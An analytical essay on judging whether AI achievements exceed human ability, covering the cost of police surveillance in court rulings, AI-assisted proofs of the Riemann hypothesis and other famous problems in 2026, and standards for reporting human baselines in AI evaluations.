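All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that this was a search, but they disagreed about why. Antonin Scalia's majority opinion said it was a search because the agents had physically interfered with the Jeep. Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought the interference was trivial and the four weeks of monitoring mattered more. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". The same monitoring would then have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so people could reasonably expect that in most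 cases the police "simply could not" do it.

Scalia replied that, even if it would have taken a large team, the Court's earlier decisions suggested that the team would have acted lawfully. Unlike Alito, he was relying on what the police could do in principle rather than in practice. Sonia Sotomayor, who joined Scalia's opinion but also wrote her own, did not think it decisive that the police might have obtained the same information by ordinary lawful means. She argued that GPS tracking is so cheap that it escapes the usual checks on abuse, such as limited police resources.

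Alito accepted that his reasoning might give a different result for an extraordinary crime, because the police might have paid for the large team. The same four weeks of tracking could then count as a search if the suspect sells drugs but not if the suspect is planning a massacre.

He gave no figures for the cost, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated it in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They valued an FBI agent's time at 50 dollars an hour. One agent can follow a suspect on foot for that amount, but the suspect may notice or lose a single follower. Covert pursuit therefore takes about five agents, to cover every direction the suspect might turn. With a beeper, the radio transmitter that police used in the 1980s, two agents are enough.

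| Method of tracking | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 |
| Mobile phone, through the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The GPS device costs so little because agents only have to install and remove it. Over 28 days, the five cars cost 770 times as much as the device.

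Bankston and Soltani proposed as a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. The rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions, which had allowed the police to follow a beeper on public roads without a warrant. They admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A bigger weakness is that they compare each technique only with the generation before it, so moderate steps could add up to a very large one without ever breaking the rule. The same problem arises when a company compares each AI model only with the previous one. Their figures also leave out the cost of reading what the devices record, which was considerable when an agent had to go through 2,000 pages and is much lower if an AI can do it.

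In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer has been. It called such records "effortlessly compiled" and compared them with the GPS data in *Jones*. Unlike that data, phone records let the police find out months later where someone went, even if nobody suspected that person at the time. Officers can't follow someone retroactively, so they could only match this by following everybody all the time. In 2007, Judge Richard Posner had described mass GPS tracking as an alternative to hiring another 10 million police officers.

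### Number-plate cameras

Courts are now considering the same question about Flock Safety's AI-enabled cameras, which photograph passing cars and store their number plates in a database that police can search. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma ...* (2026) describes a case in which a deputy sheriff near Tulsa looked up a car whose only suspicious feature was its Californian plates. The lookup returned more than fifty sightings in several states over a month. In October 2026 Judge Sara Hill ruled that it was a search under the Fourth Amendment, relying on *Carpenter* and a 2026 decision about Google's location records.

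Most courts have ruled the other way. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in November Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. He wrote that a camera provides only a snapshot of a car on a public road and that a court may not speculate about what Flock's system might do in future.

Lewis is right that fifty sightings of a car in a month, fewer than two a day, reveal far less than the constant tracking in *Jones*. A police officer at the roadside could have made any one of those sightings, but only if the officer was already there, noting every plate, before anyone had a reason to care about that car.

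Lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2025), who are challenging the Flock camera system in Norfolk, Virginia, counted 176 cameras in the city. Posting one person at each camera day and night, at Bankston and Soltani's rate of 50 dollars an hour, would cost about 77 million dollars a year, even if one person could write down every plate on a busy road. That is about 438,000 dollars for each camera, whereas Flock charges a few thousand.

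By the ten-times rule, the cameras would already need a warrant. The federal court in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) considered how much the system records rather than its cost savings, and warned that the constitutional balance could tip the other way as the cameras become more numerous and capable. Under that approach, a city could come to need a warrant by adding cameras, even if an officer with a notebook could do everything each camera did.

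## Four mathematical results of 2026 as test cases

Between September and early December 2026, AI systems solved three famous mathematical problems and half of a fourth.

| Problem | What the AI proofs establish | Posed in | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | The equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, given a smooth outside force | 2000, as a prize problem | 8 September |
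| Yang–Mills | The quantum theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined | 2000, as a prize problem | 26 October |
| Riemann hypothesis | The prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution | 1859 | 20 November |
| VP versus VNP | Some simply defined formulas have no fast method of evaluation | 1979 | by early December |

The Yang–Mills result counts as half because the prize also requires a proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. That part was still open in late November.

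Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, writes that AI "had overtaken humans" in what may be their hardest mental work. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on a rival proof, calling the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". But Kasparov played Deep Blue directly, whereas no team of unaided mathematicians raced these systems under agreed rules.

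Past human failures can't prove the strong claim that a problem was beyond human ability. It is easier to test the weaker claim that a hundred specialists, working full time without AI, would have had less than a 50% chance of solving it within ten years.

### Years open and years of work

The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, but mathematicians spent less time than that trying to prove it. Scientific American reported in May 2026 that hardly anyone was working on it.

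How much the long wait proves depends on how much work specialists did during it. If *N* independent attempts have all failed, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*N*. If specialists had put in only 167 years of full-time work, one for each calendar year, the chance of success per year of work could be as high as 1.8 per cent. At that rate, a hundred specialists would almost certainly succeed within ten years. If they had put in 5,000 years, the chance per year would be below 0.06 per cent, and the same hundred people would have at most a 45 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years, so the weaker claim would be true.

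Nobody has counted the years of work. The calculation also treats every year alike, although a specialist in 2026 knew far more number theory than one in 1900.

Mathematicians probably avoided the problem because they thought it was hopeless, and their opinion is evidence too. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. If he thought people with AI might need until 2050, he could hardly have expected people without AI to succeed by 2036. This is probably the best evidence for the weaker claim about the Riemann hypothesis, although the proof came 24 years earlier than Tao guessed.

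There is also less reason to suspect that AI companies picked the Riemann hypothesis because it suited their systems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch.

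### Masullo's draft

A correct proof by an unaided person would refute the strong beyond-human claim, and for a few hours on 20 November there seemed to be one. That day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Soon afterwards Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo containing a proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a larger family of functions. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described the draft as "all human, with no AI".

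Masullo had started the work as a graduate student at Stanford and spent about twelve years on it. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading it closely for months. The plan was for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing the text before anyone announced it.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The Chinese news agency 财联社 described the problems on 25 November in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). One key calculation may be wrong, and another step does not follow. The part that should deliver the final conclusion contains only placeholder text, without the central theorem or its proof. Masullo said that he knew of many errors and had meant to spend about a year revising. He also said that the mathematics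 was complete and only the writing remained, which is hard to reconcile with the missing theorem unless he has it in his notes. Conrad said that the manuscript was undergoing major revision.

The number theorist Frank Calegari had doubts before he saw the draft. Writing as Persiflage in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), he recalled rumours from around 2017 that Masullo had proved this and several other great conjectures. He had never met Masullo, but said that every report he heard made him doubt that anything would come of it. He was also wary of the AI error reports, because ChatGPT often treats easily fixed mistakes as serious.

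If Masullo can repair the proof, at least one person would have needed little more than twelve years to do what Alpöge and Claude did, and the claim about a hundred specialists would look doubtful. If he can't, we learn much less, because his failure would just add twelve years to the total in the calculation above.

### How much was already there

Every proof uses earlier work, so the AI proofs' reliance on it is weak evidence that humans could have found them. It is more useful to ask how far specialists still were from each result.

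Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had a promising method for the Navier–Stokes equations. Tao (2026) explained it on Mastodon on 8 September. They start with a flow and add a small ripple that varies over very short distances. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, in time to amplify the next, finer one. The ripples hardly affect the larger flow. The solution blows up when infinitely many of these stages happen in a finite time. The two mathematicians had made this work on similar equations with an outside force, but the force was not smooth.

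Alpöge and Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, found a way to use a smooth force for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They published earlier than planned, on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) gives both sides of the dispute that followed. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

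If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's system had something like Gowers's "small hint", except that the machine received it. If OpenAI is right, two groups found the same method independently, which suggests that it was a natural one to try. Neither account gives much support to the claim that the result was beyond human ability. But both groups used AI, so the dispute is not evidence that people would have completed the work without it.

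Other researchers were making progress with less AI. In another post that day, Tao (2026) described an unrelated result by Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, who used a neural network to find a promising candidate for a blow-up of the Euler equations with no outside force. They used language models mostly for secondary tasks such as searching the literature. They had not proved that the candidate works, and Tao thought a proof might still take an enormous effort.

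In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations. Both proofs again made heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the expected paths, which is to find an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies close to it. Specialists therefore already had the plan, and the AI probably contributed mainly by carrying it out.

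The Riemann proof seems to have needed much more. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Few people can know all of that well. The members of a team might cover it between them, but they would still have to notice which pieces fit together.

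When a proof is published without crediting its sources, readers can't easily judge how far specialists were from finding it themselves. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), who formed a committee of five outside experts, accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, says that the hundreds of papers OpenAI released in October also broke mathematicians' rules on attribution, despite containing "some tremendous ideas".

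This is unfair to the people who did the work and distorts the comparison. Suppose a proof has ten difficult steps and seven come from old papers. A reader who sees no citations may credit the AI with all ten and conclude that people were far from a proof, when they lacked only three steps. Those three might still have been the hardest. Gowers thought that OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, but that nobody should credit the solution itself to a human.

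### Two proofs on one day

The VP versus VNP problem, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to evaluate a formula. Two standard examples use a square table of numbers. If the rows of the table are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, then

> determinant = *ad* − *bc*, and
>
> permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

For a table with *n* rows and columns, a computer can find the determinant in about *n*³ steps, while the best known general methods for the permanent take about *n* × 2ⁿ, even though the two formulas look equally difficult. With 50 rows, that means 125,000 steps for the determinant and about 56 million billion for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that no method could evaluate permanents in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

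Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (December 2026) covers proofs that two AI laboratories released on the same day. Perhaps the existing ideas were developed enough that anyone capable would soon have found a proof, or perhaps the two systems are so alike that they succeed at the same things.

Neither explanation accounts for the exact day. Two laboratories working independently, each equally likely to finish on any day of a particular year, would have a 1 in 365 chance of finishing on the same day. A shared date is more likely to come about because one group hears of the other's result and hurries. Vakil released Masullo's draft because of Alpöge's announcement, and outside events had also pushed Alpöge and Buckmaster to publish early in September. The fact to explain is that both laboratories had a proof within the same few weeks or months, after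 47 years without one.

This has happened to people too. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to any limit. Riemann's work of 1859 and later advances in analysis had made a proof possible, and both men built on them. But they also had similar training and had read much of the same work.

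Specialists could try to tell which explanation is right by studying the proofs. If both proofs depend on an idea that people had published shortly before, human specialists might have found a proof soon afterwards. But if no specialist had considered the idea the proofs share, the better explanation is that the systems are similar, and the second proof adds little to the first as evidence of what AI can do.

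### Who steered

Quanta Magazine's first report on the Riemann proof described months of repeated work in which Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude. By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic seems to have said how many hours he spent or how much computing Claude used. It is also unclear when to start counting his hours, because he had been interested in the problem since he was a student.

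MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) gives Alpöge's account of who did what. He started with an easier version of the problem, then moved the work to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude came up with a key step near the end, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

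A few words of early guidance can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a proof search, one hint cut the search time from 120 years to about six weeks. If Alpöge's choice of setting had a similar effect, the proof shows what an expert can do with Claude, but not what Claude can do without one.

In his post on the Riemann proof, Calegari was unsure how much of Alpöge's success with AI comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing, though he thought it was surely some of both. Giving the same model to someone who knows no number theory would help to answer this, but Alpöge used an internal model that outsiders could not try.

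There is no agreed way to divide the credit. In June thousands of mathematicians began signing the Leiden Declaration, which says that credit and responsibility belong to humans. OpenAI puts only the company's name on its results, while Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine several roles, such as having the idea, writing the text, answering questions about it and being embarrassed by its mistakes. The idea for the Riemann proof came from both Alpöge and Claude, and Claude presumably wrote most of the code, but only Alpöge can be embarrassed by any mistakes.

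The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has the same difficulty. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether to pay (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

### Machine hours and human years

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who only copied it, at one line every 30 seconds, would need about 142,000 hours, or 71 working years of 2,000 hours each.

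Typing time isn't a stable measure even of copying. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, puts this compact edition at about 76,000 lines, which would take 633 hours to type, or about four months. The rewrite cut the typing time by a factor of more than 200 but didn't make the theorems any easier to discover.

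The Navier–Stokes figures look more like a measure of thinking. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which makes at most 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years. This total does not show that one mathematician would have needed 440 years.

To convert agent-hours into human hours, we would have to know what share of them contributed to the proof and how fast an agent works compared with a person. If 1 per cent of the hours were useful and agents work at human speed, the useful work comes to 4.4 years. If half were useful and agents work five times as fast as people, it comes to 1,100 years. OpenAI's announcement does not give enough information to tell which estimate is closer.

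A deeper difficulty is that mathematicians do not search as the agents did. A specialist might see immediately that an approach a thousand agents spent a day on is hopeless, or might never think of the approach that worked. METR can say that a software task takes people two hours because people have done it in about that time. Nobody has proved the Navier–Stokes result without AI, so there is no human time to measure. A group of 10,000 mathematicians would not finish in 88 hours, if only because they would need longer than that to organize themselves.

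### A proof that nobody understands

People sometimes assume that they could not have found a proof because they can't follow it. Tao ranked the three results of 20 November by how well people had "digested" them. The Euler proof was readable, and the Navier–Stokes proof was technically readable but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge had not published a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He did publish a short sketch of the argument, which one expert told Quanta Magazine "reads like it was written by an insane person".

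The proof is nevertheless correct. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, eight days before the announcement:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the ordinary one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

By the day after the announcement, the Lean community had checked all four for the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein ran similar checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checking program found no errors.

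The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think this is not enough. In *After Math*, about Navier–Stokes, they distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to one another and use elsewhere. A genuine proof has to be both. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. On this view, OpenAI has given mathematicians an answer but not a solution. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede extend the argument to the newer result.

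Conrad made a related complaint about Alpöge, telling the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari asked in reply whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the bin. He argued that Conrad's attitude comes from a time, now over, when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. He borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's comparison to an endless library of every possible text. Alpöge had found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf, and now everyone could try to read it. Calegari later agreed with a critic that this made Alpöge sound too passive. The comparison also leaves out how hard it is to find the right book, since there are far too many possible texts to try each in turn.

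De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean check provides certainty, so the two sides mostly disagree about what the word "proof" means. In a comparison with people, this is a disagreement about the task, *T*. If the task was to establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, Alpöge and Claude did it and no unaided person had. If it was to explain why the hypothesis is true, nobody had done it by early December, so there was no AI achievement for people to match.

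De Toffoli and Duede's standard also applies to people. They point out that an argument that conveys a grand idea but fails to establish its conclusion is no more a genuine proof than a page of unreadable code. Masullo's current draft fails their test because it does not establish its conclusion.

A commenter on Calegari's post gave the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, as an example of a human-made proof that nobody fully understands. Many mathematicians wrote it over decades, and it runs to thousands of pages. Since people can together produce a proof that none of them fully understands, a proof that nobody yet understands is weak evidence that only a machine could have found it.

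The Riemann proof may not stay obscure for long. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, though it still relies on thirteen statements it does not fully prove. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

The Navier–Stokes case is more complicated because OpenAI published both a Lean proof and a written one. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two do not correspond. The Lean check therefore establishes the theorem but doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

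### Once the answer is out

To test the claim about a hundred specialists, an experimenter would now need a hundred who haven't heard about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the people best qualified to attempt the problem are also the most likely to have read about the proof or attended the lecture.

Even specialists who had avoided the details would know too much. Before September, someone working on Navier–Stokes had to decide whether to look for a blow-up or try to prove that none can happen. Someone who divided their time equally between the two can now devote all of it to the right one. Nearly everyone already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the direction was never much in doubt. But a specialist who hears only that the proof uses the Langlands program learns that existing theory is powerful enough and roughly where to look.

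Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He was worried about the future of the field, since specialists learn a great deal from working on such problems. A solution also spoils the problem as an experiment, because people who have seen it can no longer attempt the problem independently. Chess does not have this difficulty, since a person and a program can always play another game.

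Even Masullo can no longer provide a clean comparison. Other people have used AI to find errors in his draft, and he will presumably read their reports. He can also read the Lean proof. If he publishes a correct version in 2027, nobody will be sure that he would have found it unaided. His draft as it stood on 20 November is better evidence, because specialists can still check whether it contains an idea that would have worked.

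## How to report a human comparison so that it can be checked

Researchers can no longer run a clean trial of whether people could have proved the Riemann hypothesis. For problems that are still open, and for ordinary tests, they can set the conditions beforehand and publish them with the result, but few have done so.

### What reports leave out

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the papers that introduced 101 tests in which AI models answer questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline (a measurement of how well people do on the same questions). Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

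In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues used research on measurement and AI evaluation to draw up a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They applied it to 115 baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support many claims of superhuman performance.

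Small samples are a common weakness. If ten people take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average is uncertain by about 11 points either way. A model that beats that average by seven points may not be better than people of that kind.

Kang and colleagues also measured how much the missing details matter. They took 960 questions from ten tests, cut each to two possible answers, and varied how people saw the pictures. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question got 67 per cent right. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81 per cent. Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat the people who had a glimpse, but only 6 beat those who could take their time.

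Even with unlimited viewing time, people did not match some published human scores. On a test called V\*, which asks about small details in large pictures, the published human score is almost 99 per cent. The people in this study scored at most 61 per cent, and guessing would give 50. They could not zoom in, and the details may have been too small to see on their screens.

### Getting people to do their best

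The most detailed requirements for human comparisons come from work on dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how AI companies report tests of whether a model knows enough to help someone make chemical or biological weapons. If a company compares the model with people, it should at least state:

- how many people took part and what qualifications they had,
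- how they scored,
- how much time they had, and
- what resources they could use, such as the internet or design software.

To get full marks, the company must also explain how it recruited and motivated people, how long they actually spent on a typical question, how uncertain their scores are, and how their test differed from the model's. In an invented example of good reporting, 15 experts earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores, and 14 of them rate their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

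McCaslin and colleagues treat poor motivation as a source of error because evaluators work hard to get the best out of the model, trying different prompts, giving it tools and sometimes keeping the best of several answers. If evaluators then give bored volunteers ten minutes, the human score will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. A low human score also helps a company that wants to advertise its model as superhuman. A company that wants to show its model is safe has the opposite incentive, because a high human score makes the model look less capable.

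Companies sometimes leave out the human score. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six tests, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three.

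They pointed out a flaw in one of those added comparisons. On a virology test, the experts had to pick every correct answer to each question, while Gemini had to pick only one, which can be much easier. OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent when they had to pick one answer, but 44 and 35 per cent when they had to pick every correct one.

McCaslin and colleagues accept that a human baseline is sometimes illegal, too expensive or uninformative. In those cases, they say, the company should explain why it has no baseline and offer another reference point, such as a score that a panel of experts has agreed would be worrying. They warn against relying only on comparisons with other models, because these can hide a gradual build-up of risk.

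### Ordinary adults or experts?

Burnell and colleagues, who also propose giving people and AI equal tools, want to test a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The AI gets a score for each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, equal to the percentage of the sample it beats.

The rule suits a test of whether an AI has the full range of human abilities. An AI that does worse than half the sample at planning, for example, will probably struggle with some ordinary jobs, however good it is at mathematics. A sample of physicists would misrepresent what people in general can do.

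But such a sample contains very few people who are exceptional at any one thing. If one adult in 50,000 is a research mathematician, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 2 per cent chance of including one. An AI could beat everybody in the sample at mathematics and still be worse than every professional mathematician. Burnell and colleagues admit that no practical sample is likely to capture everything people can do, and say that an AI in the top 1 per cent on all ten faculties would need further study.

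Experts are the better choice when the claim is about the limits of human ability, or when an AI might replace experts. For example, a model that beats the average adult at virology may still be little help to someone planning a biological attack. Because a microbiologist may know little about how to spread a disease, McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to report the experts' exact fields as well as their degrees or experience.

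### Grading how much the AI did

A comparison also needs to say how much of the AI's result was its own work. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a label with a letter and a number for mathematical results. The letter describes who did the work:

| Level | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| H | mainly people, with minor help from AI |
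| C | people and AI, both in an essential way |
| A | essentially the AI alone, though people may pose the question and write the paper |

The number runs from 0, for something like a student exercise, to 4, for a breakthrough that comes perhaps once in a generation. Feng and colleagues rated a paper by their system Aletheia as A2, meaning the AI did the mathematics and the result was good enough for a research journal. The Riemann proof would presumably be C4, since both Alpöge and Claude supplied essential ideas.

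They also propose a "human-AI interaction card", which lists in order what people asked and what the AI contributed, with links to the full text. For one paper, the card shows that Aletheia supplied the outline and main ideas for a proof and that people worked out the details. A reader learns much more from this card than from the label C2.

Neither the label nor the card includes cost or failures. Feng and colleagues report failures elsewhere in the paper. They ran Aletheia on 700 of Erdős's problems that a website listed as open, and it produced 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. On the other four, the AI was the first to find at least part of the answer. The best of these four results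 is labelled A1, and it would have the same label if Aletheia had tried only that problem.

Level H also contains an enough-time claim. The level covers routine proofs that the human author "could have supplied", but its definition does not say in how much time or with what help. One paper at this level needed a limit on how long a certain algorithm can take. The mathematician Carlo Pagano found one after some effort, and some of his colleagues found variants of his argument. Aletheia then found a limit better than all of theirs. Feng and colleagues say that the human authors could have supplied the AI's part themselves. That is true of finding a limit good enough for the paper, which Pagano had already done, but nobody has shown that they could have found Aletheia's better one.

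Other scales define the levels differently. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the highest level of autonomy includes cases where the researcher gives the AI initial intuitions, a research plan and a list of failed approaches. Feng and colleagues might well call the same work a collaboration.

The levels also leave out how much mathematics the AI started with. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes an imaginary system, MathZero, that starts with only the foundations and has to rediscover the rest. A more practical suggestion is to train a language model only on mathematics from before a certain date and compare its discoveries with what people found afterwards. This comparison would include how long people actually took, because historians know roughly when they made each discovery.

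### When no person has succeeded

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim doubts that the usual tests would reveal an AI far better than the best people. He imagines testing chess programs in 1970 by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The method would have worked for decades, but by the late 1990s it would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won.

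Suppose a test of cancer detection treats doctors' readings of scans as the correct answers, and the doctors are correct for 90 per cent of the scans. An AI that is always right will score 90 per cent, while an AI that copies all of the doctors' mistakes will score 100. If the perfect AI finds a cancer that no doctor can see, the test counts it as an error, unless somebody checks a year later whether the patient became ill.

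Manheim's own exception is competition. Chess programs play one another, and their results give each a rating. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the usual formula for the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

> 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 91 per cent and a lead of 800 gives 99 per cent. So if program A is 400 points ahead of the world champion, and program B is 400 points ahead of A, the champion should score about one point in 100 games against B. Nobody has to arrange the match. The prediction could still be wrong, because B may have found a weakness in A that the champion does not share.

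Researchers can also measure how much time or money it takes to reach a fixed result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and AI models choose machine learning experiments. Each participant, human or AI, described the experiments they wanted, and the same AI programmer carried them out so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. A model got a multiplier of 2 if it needed 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40.

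Twenty-four experts were recruited for eight tasks and paid to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The comparison used the best human attempt at each task. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent range from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The comparison somewhat favoured people, because the model's figure is an average over several runs and not its best.

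Once a model passes the expert's best score, a higher score does not raise its multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with a slightly older model, and the older model with the experts, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. Their results also depend on what they measure. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled about every three months, but the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months.

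Researchers who count the unsolved mathematics problems an AI solves need a list drawn up beforehand, or companies will count only their successes. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used several well-known lists, including Hilbert's and the Millennium problems, and by August had found three entries that people had solved with AI that year, one of which was half of a problem. The Riemann hypothesis, which followed in November, is on at least three such lists, so a careless count would include it more than once.

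"Unsolved" can also mean only that nobody has updated the list. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the main website between January 2024 and August 2025, although people had solved some of them years earlier. Even when a problem is truly open, hardly anyone may have tried it. A conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 is a better example of a problem people have tried. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, they failed to prove it then and in several later attempts before an AI solved it. At least two suitable people had therefore tried seriously, though nobody seems to have recorded how many hours they spent.

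*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids most of these problems. Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models then tried every one without human help, on a budget of 300 dollars per problem, and had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none. The result is much less dramatic than the headlines of that autumn. It includes the failures and the price, but no human results.

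### Two claims rewritten

Feng and colleagues make an enough-time claim when they say that many open questions are probably within reach of existing methods and have lacked only the time and attention of the right experts. With every condition filled in, a version for Erdős's problems might be:

> One mathematician has at least a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem drawn at random from the 652 that were open in August 2026, given four weeks of full-time work costing 8,000 dollars. The mathematician has published in the relevant field in the past five years, has not seen a solution, and can use a library and ordinary mathematical software but no AI.

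To test the claim, someone could draw 40 problems and hire 40 mathematicians, for 320,000 dollars. If the true probability were 10 per cent, we would expect about four to succeed, and there would be only a 1.5 per cent chance that all 40 failed. Forty failures would therefore be good evidence against the claim. They would be weaker evidence against what Feng and colleagues wrote in early 2026, because AI has since solved some of the easier problems, taking them off the list.

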